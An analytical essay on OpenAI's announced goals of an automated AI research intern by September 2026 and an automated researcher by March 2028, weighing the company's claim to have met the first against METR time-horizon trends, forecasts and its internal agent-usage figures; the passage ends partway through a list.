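# OpenAI's September 2026 research-intern deadline and the credibility of its March 2028 target

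## The two dates OpenAI announced in October 2025

In October 2025, the leaders of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced internal goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern was meant to speed up the work of OpenAI's own researchers, while the researcher was meant to carry out larger projects by itself. People outside the company care about these dates because progress could become much faster if AI systems take over the work of making better AI systems. Safety methods and laws would then have less time to catch up.

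OpenAI met the first deadline, by its own account. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September 2026, the company wrote that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements" and was making strong progress toward the second. This is some evidence that OpenAI will meet its March 2028 target, but weaker evidence than a kept deadline usually is, because OpenAI chose the goal, measured the result and announced it, and had named no test when it set the date. Its chief scientist also thought the first goal was already near when he announced it, and he made no such remark about the second.

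### What Altman and Pachocki said

OpenAI (2025) announced the dates on 28 October in an hour-long livestream with Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. The main news that day was the restructuring OpenAI had just completed. Taylor (2025), the chair of its board, explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that a nonprofit now named the OpenAI Foundation would control a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which had become a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated public mission alongside its duty to shareholders). But Altman began the presentation with research, saying that unusual openness about specific goals was in the public interest, and covered the restructuring near the end.

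Pachocki then gave the dates. Altman repeated them in his own words a few minutes later and afterwards posted a written recap on X. The three versions differ, and nobody published a fuller specification at the time.

| | By September 2026 | By March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, livestream | "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", by spending a significant amount of compute | a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects"; a "fully automated AI researcher" |
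| Altman, livestream | "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" | "a legitimate AI researcher" |
| Altman, recap on X | "an automated AI research intern", "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" | "a true automated AI researcher" |

Pachocki's version of the first goal is the most specific. He said the system would make OpenAI's researchers meaningfully faster and would use a great deal of compute, the processing power that AI models run on. Altman's spoken version gives only the system's rank, that of an intern. His written version omits the effect on researchers but specifies hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run these models. Apart from the dates, that is the only figure in any of the three versions, and it measures the resources used rather than the results. It is also ambiguous, because Altman didn't say whether the GPUs would run one system working intensively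 on a single problem or many copies of an intern at once.

The informative words in the 2028 target are "autonomously" and "larger", while "fully", "legitimate" and "true" only add emphasis. Nobody said how large a project had to be, or how much of the choosing people would still do. Near the end of the livestream, in answer to a question about meaning and jobs, Pachocki did say that he expected people to keep setting the high-level goals. So even a fully automated researcher may work on problems that people have picked.

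Both goals describe an agent, which is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. An agent that edits training code, launches an experiment, reads the results and tries again is doing at least part of the work of research in this sense, while a chatbot that answers a question about a training method is not.

The goals also lead toward recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Pachocki introduced the dates by asking what systems that accelerate the development of future AI would look like. Altman used the phrase only in passing, when a viewer asked about working with rival labs. He said he could imagine the world agreeing to study the matter carefully together before entering a phase of recursive self-improvement. By the following September, the term had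 become central to how OpenAI described its own work. In *Research acceleration*, a short note on the announcement, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) remarked that RSI seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, in the same week, Pachocki was calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules.

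Both men hedged the dates unusually bluntly for a company presentation. Pachocki said just before giving them that OpenAI "absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Altman said that the company might be totally wrong and had set goals and "missed them miserably before", and on X he wrote that it "may totally fail". Each also made a more confident remark about the first date. Pachocki thought the intern was "actually quite close", and Altman later gave OpenAI "a realistic shot" at a tremendously important step in capability by September 2026. They seem to have been surer of the intern than of the researcher, but neither put a probability on either goal, so we can't tell by how much.

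### The five-hour yardstick

Pachocki proposed measuring progress by how long people would need to do the tasks that models can perform. Researchers call this a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model that completes five-hour tasks on half its attempts will be far more reliable on much shorter ones, so its time horizon will be much shorter if it has to succeed nine times in ten.

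In October 2025 Pachocki said that the models of the time could handle tasks of about five hours, but he gave no success rate. He cited models matching the best people in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. Contestants work in five-hour sessions, which is presumably where the figure comes from. These results are decent evidence of reasoning ability, but rather weak evidence that models can do five hours of research. A session contains several problems, so each is meant to take less than five hours. The problems are also fully specified, and a program can score the answers. Much of a research intern's work would lack both features. The codebase is large and badly documented, an experiment may fail for reasons unrelated to the idea, and someone has to decide whether a small improvement is real.

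The horizon had been lengthening fast for several years, and Pachocki expected that to continue, partly through better algorithms and partly through more computation. He pointed in particular to test-time compute, the computation a model uses to think about a problem after its training is over, which he thought could grow by orders of magnitude. Models at the time used little computation on any one problem compared with what people would gladly pay for to get a scientific breakthrough, and he said that using entire data centres would be acceptable for problems that really matter. On this view, models can do an intern's work once they can work for longer and their owner is willing to pay for it. That explains why compute appears in his wording of the first goal, and probably why GPUs appear in Altman's. It also ties the research goals to the other large announcement in the livestream, about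 $1.4 trillion of commitments for computing infrastructure. Altman said OpenAI would need much more than that if the research succeeded. The dates were therefore part of a case for spending as well as research planning, which is a reason to read them with some care, though not a reason to think them insincere.

Pachocki did not place either goal on his own scale, for example by saying that an intern would need a horizon of so many days and a researcher one of so many months. During the questions, Altman wondered aloud what product would suit a task that would take people five years or five centuries. OpenAI attached a length to the first goal only in September 2026, when it defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". If a few days means three working days of eight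 hours, that is 24 hours, nearly five times Pachocki's figure of five hours. Reaching it takes a little more than two doublings in a little over ten months. If OpenAI had published that number with the date, outsiders could have followed its progress and argued in advance about which tasks should count.

### Why a dated goal and not a definition of AGI

A viewer asked when AGI (artificial general intelligence, very roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do) would happen. Pachocki answered that people would look back on the present years as the transition. He said OpenAI had once imagined AGI arriving at a single point, but had come to see the transition as more continuous. Milestones such as beating people at chess, then at Go, then handling natural language and mathematics had each looked like an obvious step to AGI. He now treated them as rough indications of how many years remained.

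Altman said the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". He found it more useful to name a goal, a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

He had reason to be tired of the word AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is hard to turn into a test, and a great deal of money had come to depend on it. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest backer, reaching AGI would end some of Microsoft's rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the years. According to press reports from December 2024, one version tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits that early investors were entitled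 to, about $100 billion. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so too early (Fortune, 2025).

That changed on the day of the livestream. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel did so, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. So within a single day OpenAI accepted an outside judge for one milestone and named none for two others. The likely explanation is dull. Microsoft stood to lose money from a premature declaration of AGI and could insist on a referee, while no contract turned on whether OpenAI had a research intern. (The panel had a short life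 in any case. Willison reads a further revision of the partnership, in April 2026, as the end of the whole clause.)

Altman's preference is defensible because a dated goal can visibly fail, whereas a prediction of AGI can't while the term has no agreed meaning. But that advantage depends on defining the goal, as the second half of his sentence says, and in the livestream OpenAI gave no definition beyond the phrases in the table above. "Automated AI researcher" is narrower than AGI but not obviously easier to recognise.

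### No test and no judge

Forecasters' standard remedy for this is a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that defines what would count as the forecast coming true. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, compares these criteria to a legal contract because readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether a given outcome satisfies the terms. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example of a question that lacks such a rule. It has no definite answer because, for a driverless taxi company, "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those may come months apart.

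"Research intern" is also ambiguous. It could mean an agent that fixes a researcher's code on request, one that completes a several-day task in half its attempts, or a group of agents that measurably speeds up OpenAI's research as a whole. Pachocki's phrase about accelerating researchers suggests the last meaning, which is also the hardest to establish because it requires estimating how fast the research would have gone without the agents.

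By the standards of the checklist that Metaculus gives its moderators, the October statements do well on dates but badly on who decides whether the goals were met. September 2026 and March 2028 are absolute dates, so nobody can move them unnoticed. But under the checklist, the platform's administrators or an external third party should resolve a question, and the answer should not depend on whether somebody says particular words, because a speaker under pressure can choose vague ones. OpenAI's first goal was settled when OpenAI said that it had succeeded.

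Companies seldom publish tests for their internal goals, and an outsider would have struggled to run one on unreleased systems working in a private codebase. But OpenAI could have written a usable criterion without much difficulty. It could have described a set of research tasks of a stated length, a required success rate and a limit on human help, and asked an outside evaluator to confirm the result. Because it didn't, people who wanted to judge whether the goal had been met had to supply their own standard. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts of AI milestones, had a similar milestone with strict requirements, including that the system be described as autonomous. After OpenAI's announcement, FutureSearch's estimate stood at 43%, because it was very unclear whether the announcement met those requirements.

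### A forecast, a goal or a promise

Reporters interpreted the October statements differently. Stephanie Palazzolo, in The Information's *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?*, called them a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described them as plans and aims. The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, presented a goal that Altman had called plausible as something that will happen. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* strayed furthest from the statements, presenting Altman as offering the public a product in 2026, although Pachocki had spoken of interns for OpenAI's own researchers.

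A forecast is an attempt to predict the future as accurately as possible from the information available, while a goal is what you would like to happen. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter from a standard forecasting textbook, says businesses often confuse the two. A promise is a third category, which McConnell, in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, calls a commitment and defines as an undertaking to deliver defined functionality, at a specific level of quality, by a certain date. He adds that a commitment may be more or less ambitious than the estimate behind it.

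OpenAI's statements were mainly goals. Pachocki called them that, and said the company planned and organised its work around them. They were also partly forecasts, since he and Altman said what they believed was close or plausible. They were a little like promises too, because the company's two most senior figures gave exact months in public, and missing them would have been embarrassing. But they lacked the defined functionality and level of quality in McConnell's definition, and the disclaimers about failure gave OpenAI an excuse if it missed the dates.

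What OpenAI would show by meeting these dates depends on whether they are forecasts or goals. An accurate forecast of something the forecaster can't influence is evidence that the forecaster understands how fast the world is moving. Meeting a goal is different evidence, because a company can move staff and computing power toward it, choose one it already expects to reach, and, if it wrote no criterion, partly decide what counts as reaching it. A company that meets such a goal on time may be able to plan its research about a year ahead, or it may have set an easy target or interpreted the target generously. The October statements alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so it helps to know what abilities OpenAI and others expected of an intern before the outcome was known.

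## What OpenAI and outsiders expected before the deadline

In two interviews in the spring of 2026, Pachocki gave some of the details missing from the October announcement. In March he told MIT Technology Review that the intern would take on a small number of specific problems and that people could delegate tasks to it that "would take a person a few days". The researcher due in 2028 would be a group of agents that independently tackled complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that he imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still in charge and setting the goals.

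The other interview was for Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the venture capital firm Redpoint. It came out on 9 April, but Pachocki probably recorded it in March, because the host put September about six months away. The transcript, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), has the clearest account of the goal that anyone at OpenAI gave before the deadline. When the host asked how the company would know it had an intern, Pachocki answered that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work mostly by itself and in how specific its instructions have to be. He didn't expect to have a system that year that you could simply tell to "go solve alignment", meaning to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. For more specific technical ideas, such as a particular way to improve a model or run an evaluation differently, he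 thought "we have the pieces that we mostly just need to put together".

On this account, a researcher who suspects that a new mix of training data would help can give the intern that idea to test, but the researcher still has to decide to work on training data in the first place. Pachocki also said, in The Transcript Desk's edited version of the conversation, that anyone using an intern to build something larger would still have to supervise it, because someone has to see which pieces fit together. He thought models that could work alone for a couple of days were not very far off.

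### A definition that came before the result

The October wording described the intern by its rank, its effect on OpenAI's researchers and the computing power behind it. The spring interviews added the length of its tasks, how precisely people would have to specify them, and the need for supervision. OpenAI's September definition includes all three additions.

Gear Live, in *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI had graded its own work against a definition it wrote itself. That criticism is fair, but OpenAI did not make up the definition after seeing the result. Pachocki had told a reporter the length would be a few days about six months before OpenAI first published that figure in September.

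The spring wording is still weaker protection than a definition from October would have been, because by March Pachocki had seen five more months of progress. A year earlier he didn't use autocomplete and preferred to type all his code in the text editor Vim. Now, he told MIT Technology Review, models could do in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding. For some coding work, then, AI had already passed the few-day mark when he named it. He also said that he wouldn't let a model "take the reins and design the whole thing". Presumably the models still had to become reliable on more kinds of task and with less help, but he put no number on any of that in either interview, so a success rate of 50% would have fitted his description as well as one of 90%.

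### How close OpenAI's staff thought they were

When the podcast's host asked how he felt about the two dates, Pachocki first said that OpenAI's staff were using Codex, the company's coding agent, for most of their actual coding. He took this as a sign that "something here is on track". He also mentioned a research mathematics challenge called First Proof, in which mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists released unpublished problems from their own work and allowed a week to solve them. OpenAI tried the problems on a model it was still training. One problem was in the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he said that in about an hour the model came up with ideas he would have been proud to have in a week or two.

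He was more reserved about AI research itself. He said models such as GPT-5.2 Pro had produced some "minor but I think quite impactful ideas", but called these very small compared with what he expected later. That fits a goal in which people supply the ideas and the system tests them.

By July, people at OpenAI were speaking as if the research intern more or less existed already. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, a reporter for The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, about progress toward it. Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6, the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. This is evidence that the model was useful, but such a preference depends on speed and price as well as ability. A researcher may reasonably prefer a decent answer from a model in ten minutes to a better one from a student days later,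 and most tasks people give to interns don't take several days anyway. The Information also quoted OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as the company spends on hiring them. That would show how much OpenAI valued the agents, but not what they could finish without help.

### Where the published trend pointed

Outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's internal models, but they could follow the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's headline figures are for software tasks at a 50% success rate.

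At the end of 2025, the longest horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released on 24 November. That is close to the five hours Pachocki had mentioned in October. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and recalculated its estimates. The same model's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to the post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

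A horizon that starts at H hours and doubles every T days will be H × 2^(d/T) hours after d days. OpenAI's announcement on 6 September 2026 came 286 days after the release of Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is about 2.2 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by roughly 4.6. The table shows the same calculation for each of the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which lists both the old and new estimates.

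| METR's set of tasks | Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Starting horizon | Projected for 6 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Whole record | 196 days | 4 h 49 min | 13 hours |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4 h 49 min | 16 hours |
| January 2026 | Whole record | 197 days | 5 h 20 min | 15 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 5 h 20 min | 24 hours |

Only the fastest of the four trends reaches 24 hours, or three working days, almost exactly at OpenAI's deadline. The same calculation with the figures available in December 2025 gives 13 to 16 hours, or about two working days, which made OpenAI's date look slightly early. The date looked about right after METR's January revision.

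I wouldn't take the match too seriously, for two reasons. METR's tasks are software tasks, which tend to have clearer goals than research does, so the same model may have a shorter horizon on an intern's work. METR also mostly measures public models, while OpenAI's researchers can work with newer ones. At a doubling time of 165 days, a lead of a little over three months would raise the horizon from 16 hours to 24. These errors have opposite effects, and I don't know how to estimate their net effect from the published figures.

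Forecasters also disagreed about whether the fast trend would last. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But it predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because the extra progress had come from rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning (RL), which is training that scores a model's attempts and strengthens the better-scoring behaviour. A company can multiply that spending quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

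The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved the other way. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Although they had generally expected faster progress than most people, they wrote that coding agents had improved even faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes, Kokotajlo's new estimate gives 27 hours in early September, and Lifland's gives 23.

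### What forecasters expected over the winter

On 14 January the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published her predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a figure below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. If the horizon grew at a steady rate to reach her median, it would be about 15 hours in early September.

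Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were a little more cautious. Around the start of February, prices in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* implied a 71% chance of passing 16 hours by the end of the year, 53% for 20 hours and 34% for 24. The implied chance of passing 24 hours by early September was therefore at most 34%, and probably a good deal lower. METR's own staff apparently knew little that the traders didn't. One commenter had polled a dozen or so of them, and on average they gave a 68% chance of reaching 16 hours by the end of the year and 29% for 32 hours, assuming that METR was still reporting a comparable figure.

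In midwinter, most informed outsiders would have thought it somewhat unlikely that public models would reach a 24-hour horizon by OpenAI's deadline. They changed their minds quickly. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR thought 19 of the tasks would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

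In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published on 5 March, she wrote that her January forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that agents' time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Traders on Manifold also raised their forecasts. In March, prices in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a slightly better than even chance of a doubling time under four months. By June, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) gave a 96% chance of a horizon above 20 hours that year.

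If Pachocki already had "a few days" in mind in October 2025, the September 2026 target was risky then, because OpenAI needed progress to run ahead of the trend METR had published. By March 2026, when he said "a few days" in public, the news from Opus 4.6 was out and the target had become much safer. Success in September should therefore count as modest evidence of good judgment in October, and almost none of good judgment in March.

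### How often an intern has to succeed

All of these forecasts concern tasks that a model completes half the time. That is a low standard for delegating work, since a supervisor who has to check everything and redo half of it may save little time. The forecasts are very different at an 80% success rate.

The Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 3 hours among the public. The survey also asked when a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more at an 80% success rate. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters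 and 2037 for the public.

These people expected a slowdown. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 131 days, it would be nearly 6 hours by the end of December, well above all three medians. Even that fast trend would miss a strict reading of the intern goal, since it gives about 3 hours in early September 2026 and doesn't reach 24 hours until late September 2027, a year after the deadline. How surprising it would be for OpenAI to meet the goal therefore depends largely on the success rate, which it hadn't stated. A 24-hour horizon by the deadline could be on schedule at 50% success but would be a year ahead of the trend at 80%.

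### Forecasts about research itself

No prediction market on OpenAI's intern goal seems to have existed before the deadline. The closest was Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024), which asked when an AI could do "intern-level" machine learning engineering. Its creator described a model you could use instead of hiring an intern. The model should be able to turn a paper into a rough working program, tune an existing model's settings, and compare two algorithms and plot the results, without trivial mistakes such as testing a model on its own training data. It did not have to invent algorithms, speed up code or handle difficult training across many machines.

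In May 2026 the traders gave a 78% chance that this would happen by the start of 2027, and a 75% chance that it had already happened by the start of 2026, more than four months earlier. So they thought such an intern had probably existed for some time, and were mostly unsure whether the market's creator would agree. This shows how loosely "intern" can be defined. OpenAI's intern had to do more than the market's, since running experiments at OpenAI presumably involves a lot of training across many machines, but some kind of "research intern" by September would not have been surprising.

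OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a harder test, is OpenAI's own collection of research and engineering problems that had held up its projects. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations and forecasts of AI progress, included it in a survey for 2026. The organisers don't seem to have published the combined answers, but Manifold had a market built to match the survey's question, *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* In May, its median forecast was about 40%, and traders gave only about a 30% chance to a score of 50% or more. So while traders thought an intern-level engineer probably existed, they expected the best models to fail most of the problems that had stumped OpenAI's staff, even at the end of the year.

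Forecasts like these deserve some respect. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the previous year's survey were, as a group, about right on benchmarks, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. The consequences of better research agents are harder to predict than their scores. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, questioned eight experts and ten superforecasters because specialists disagreed so much about what the measurements implied.

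Cotra's two posts are the most useful evidence on how far the intern was from the researcher, because she forecast both time horizons and the automation of research. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She thought progress would basically stop if a company tried this in January. In March she raised her guess for the time horizon from 24 hours to more than 100 but kept her automation figure at 10%. She thought models were still worse than people at research judgment and creativity, and that automation was much more likely in the following three to five years than in 2026.

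She did see one way that better interns might quickly lead to something more. Long projects are often many shorter ones joined together, so agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some acting as managers and assigning the work. She doubted that this would fully work, because people on a long project rely on a sense of the whole that they never write down. She suggested that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might itself be a two-month task.

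## The September 2026 announcement and its data

OpenAI announced on Sunday 6 September 2026 that it had met its research-intern goal, "according to our measurements". The post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, has no named authors, and nearly all of it is about how the company's researchers use coding agents. The few lines about the goal define an intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

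A task is presumably well defined if somebody has already decided what the question is and what would count as an answer. Human direction allows people to correct the system as it works. The few days are the time a person would need, and an agent may take much more or much less. OpenAI didn't specify a success rate in the definition or name the measurement it used to decide whether its system met it. It described the data as a snapshot of how agents had contributed to its research in recent months, and called its measurement efforts "still preliminary".

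OpenAI gave a political reason for publishing the measurements. It thinks the public can't debate how to govern advanced AI without knowing how AI is changing research inside the companies that build it, and that governments should require those companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). The post never spells out the abbreviation. As Park (2026) notes in *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치*, a Korean-language guide to the post, a policy paper OpenAI published in June does, and uses the term for AI speeding up the development of AI. That definition is broader than AI systems doing the research themselves. Under it, a researcher who gets an agent to debug an experiment is already contributing to RSI, which helps explain why so much of the post measures usage.

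### What the agents would cost a customer

OpenAI ranked the members of its research organisation by how much they used coding agents. It valued that use at API prices, the prices an outside developer would pay for the same inference (running a trained model). By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

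Most of the growth came in July and August. Park's guide gives the median as $0 in the first week of January and $601 in mid-August. Willison described the line between those points as near zero through February, about $50 a day by April, about $150 by June, roughly flat into July, and then climbing steeply. He guessed that the climb began when OpenAI's staff got access to the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra.

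In the spring, when the median researcher was using about $50 a day, Pachocki was already saying that OpenAI's staff used Codex for most of their coding. So delegating most of the coding apparently cost little. The twelvefold rise that followed probably came largely from other things, such as running several agents at once, letting them run for longer, giving them new kinds of work, or switching to a model with a higher price per token (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A higher price raises this measure even if researchers delegate the same work.

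Token counts aren't affected by prices. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and outside academics, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. The growth in use was therefore real, and it was well under way before the jump in late July. But a wordier model also produces more tokens, so token counts don't measure how much the agents got done.

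The dollar figures are based on published API rates, which don't show what OpenAI pays to run the agents, as Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. The figures are most useful for comparing researchers. The 90th-percentile researcher used more than eleven times as much as the median researcher, so a minority of heavy users had changed how they worked far more than their colleagues.

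### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

OpenAI also totalled its agents' running time in eight-hour agent-workdays and compared it with human labour in the research organisation. Before June 2026, the agents' total was lower than the human total. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

Converting running time into eight-hour workdays makes the figure sound larger than it is. Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day. One agent running around the clock would accumulate nearly that much, as would six agents running in parallel for a little over four hours each. The second case is probably closer to what happened, because OpenAI found that a growing number of researchers were running at least four agents at once. That count included subagents, which are agents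 that another agent starts to do part of its work.

The ratio measures how long the agents run, not how much they produce, but journalists reported it as output. Kahn wrote that OpenAI's agents were producing "more than three days of research output" for every day its researchers worked, and Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* repeated the mistake in its headline. An agent might write in ten minutes a script that would have taken a person all day, or it might spend the night pursuing a mistaken idea or watching a training run in which nothing goes wrong. A slower model would raise the ratio without doing any more work.

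Researchers seem to value the agents much less than a ratio of 3.1 would suggest. OpenAI's follow-up post of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, included a survey of 101 people. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's people to have frontier agents for three months. If a team with 60% of its people and all of its agents is as good as the full team without agents, each person with agents is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.7, people without them. If every agent-workday were worth a human workday, a ratio of 3.1 would make each person with agents worth 4.1 people without them, and the team could give up about three-quarters of its people. The survey answers were guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they at least concern the value of the agents' work.

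The ratio is also an average over the whole organisation, so it can mislead when use is this uneven. If a tenth of researchers each use more than $7,000 of inference a day, they add more than $700 a day to the average, which is more than the median researcher uses. If running time is similarly concentrated, the typical researcher had well under 3.1 agent-workdays a day in August, and a few had dozens.

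OpenAI also used "researcher" broadly, for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. A manager who writes no code may hardly use agents, while an infrastructure engineer may use them constantly for work most people would call software engineering. It is hard to tell how the figures would change if they covered only the people who design experiments. OpenAI warned, too, that its usage figures covered most but not all coding agents, because its tools were changing so quickly.

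By October all the figures had grown again.

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use by the median researcher, at API prices | $601 | $2,400 | 4 times |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at API prices | over $7,000 | $23,000 | about 3 times |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per workday | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 times |

The value of the inference rose three- or fourfold while running time did not quite double, so an hour of agent time seems to have become much more expensive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a consistent warning from OpenAI that the rise could reflect a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the models behave, as well as more activity. Even so, the October median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days at list prices, so Mark Chen's remark in July about spending on Codex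 catching up with spending on hiring no longer looks like much of an exaggeration.

### More experiments and fewer questions

OpenAI wrote that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. This number is a closer measure of research than running time, since researchers can at least use an experiment to answer a question.

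OpenAI noted that the increase was correlated with the adoption of Codex, but also that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025. More chips would let researchers run more experiments even without agents. The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because researchers who use agents to launch more experiments need more compute to run them, and a company with idle chips has more reason to encourage the use of agents. A count of experiments also treats a five-minute check the same as a careful study. When agents make experiments very easy to set up, researchers will run some that they would once have thought not worth the trouble, so the average experiment may become less informative as the number rises.

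OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. If writing code and running experiments take up half of a project's time, and agents make that half ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents did their half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, and people would spend all their time on the half that agents couldn't help with. OpenAI said that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that compute may become one as well.

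The post contains no estimate of the overall speed-up. OpenAI wrote only that its findings were consistent with a common impression among its staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Pachocki had used almost the same words to describe the intern in October 2025.

The decline in requests for help is less dramatic than the other measures and in some ways more persuasive. OpenAI plotted the number of new posts per day in one of its main internal channels for technical support, where researchers ask other teams to help them with problems. The number fell, and as far as OpenAI knew, the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance decline during 2026. One team stopped holding them and used the time to improve its systems. (Kahn reported that several teams had stopped,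 but OpenAI mentioned only one.)

Researchers presumably stopped asking colleagues because agents gave them answers faster, not because they wanted to improve a statistic, and they would soon have gone back if those answers hadn't worked. The change saves time for both the people who used to ask and those who used to answer. But fixing internal infrastructure is well suited to agents because it is easy to check whether a broken job runs after the repair. An agent that is excellent at this may still be poor at working out whether a surprising result is real.

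### What researchers used agents for

OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by kind of research work, using categories from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in June 2026. O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs, and economists use it to study which kinds of work AI might affect. Its descriptions are too broad for tracking AI research. For example, the first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything they do.

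Epoch AI's alternative divides the work of a frontier AI company's researchers into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
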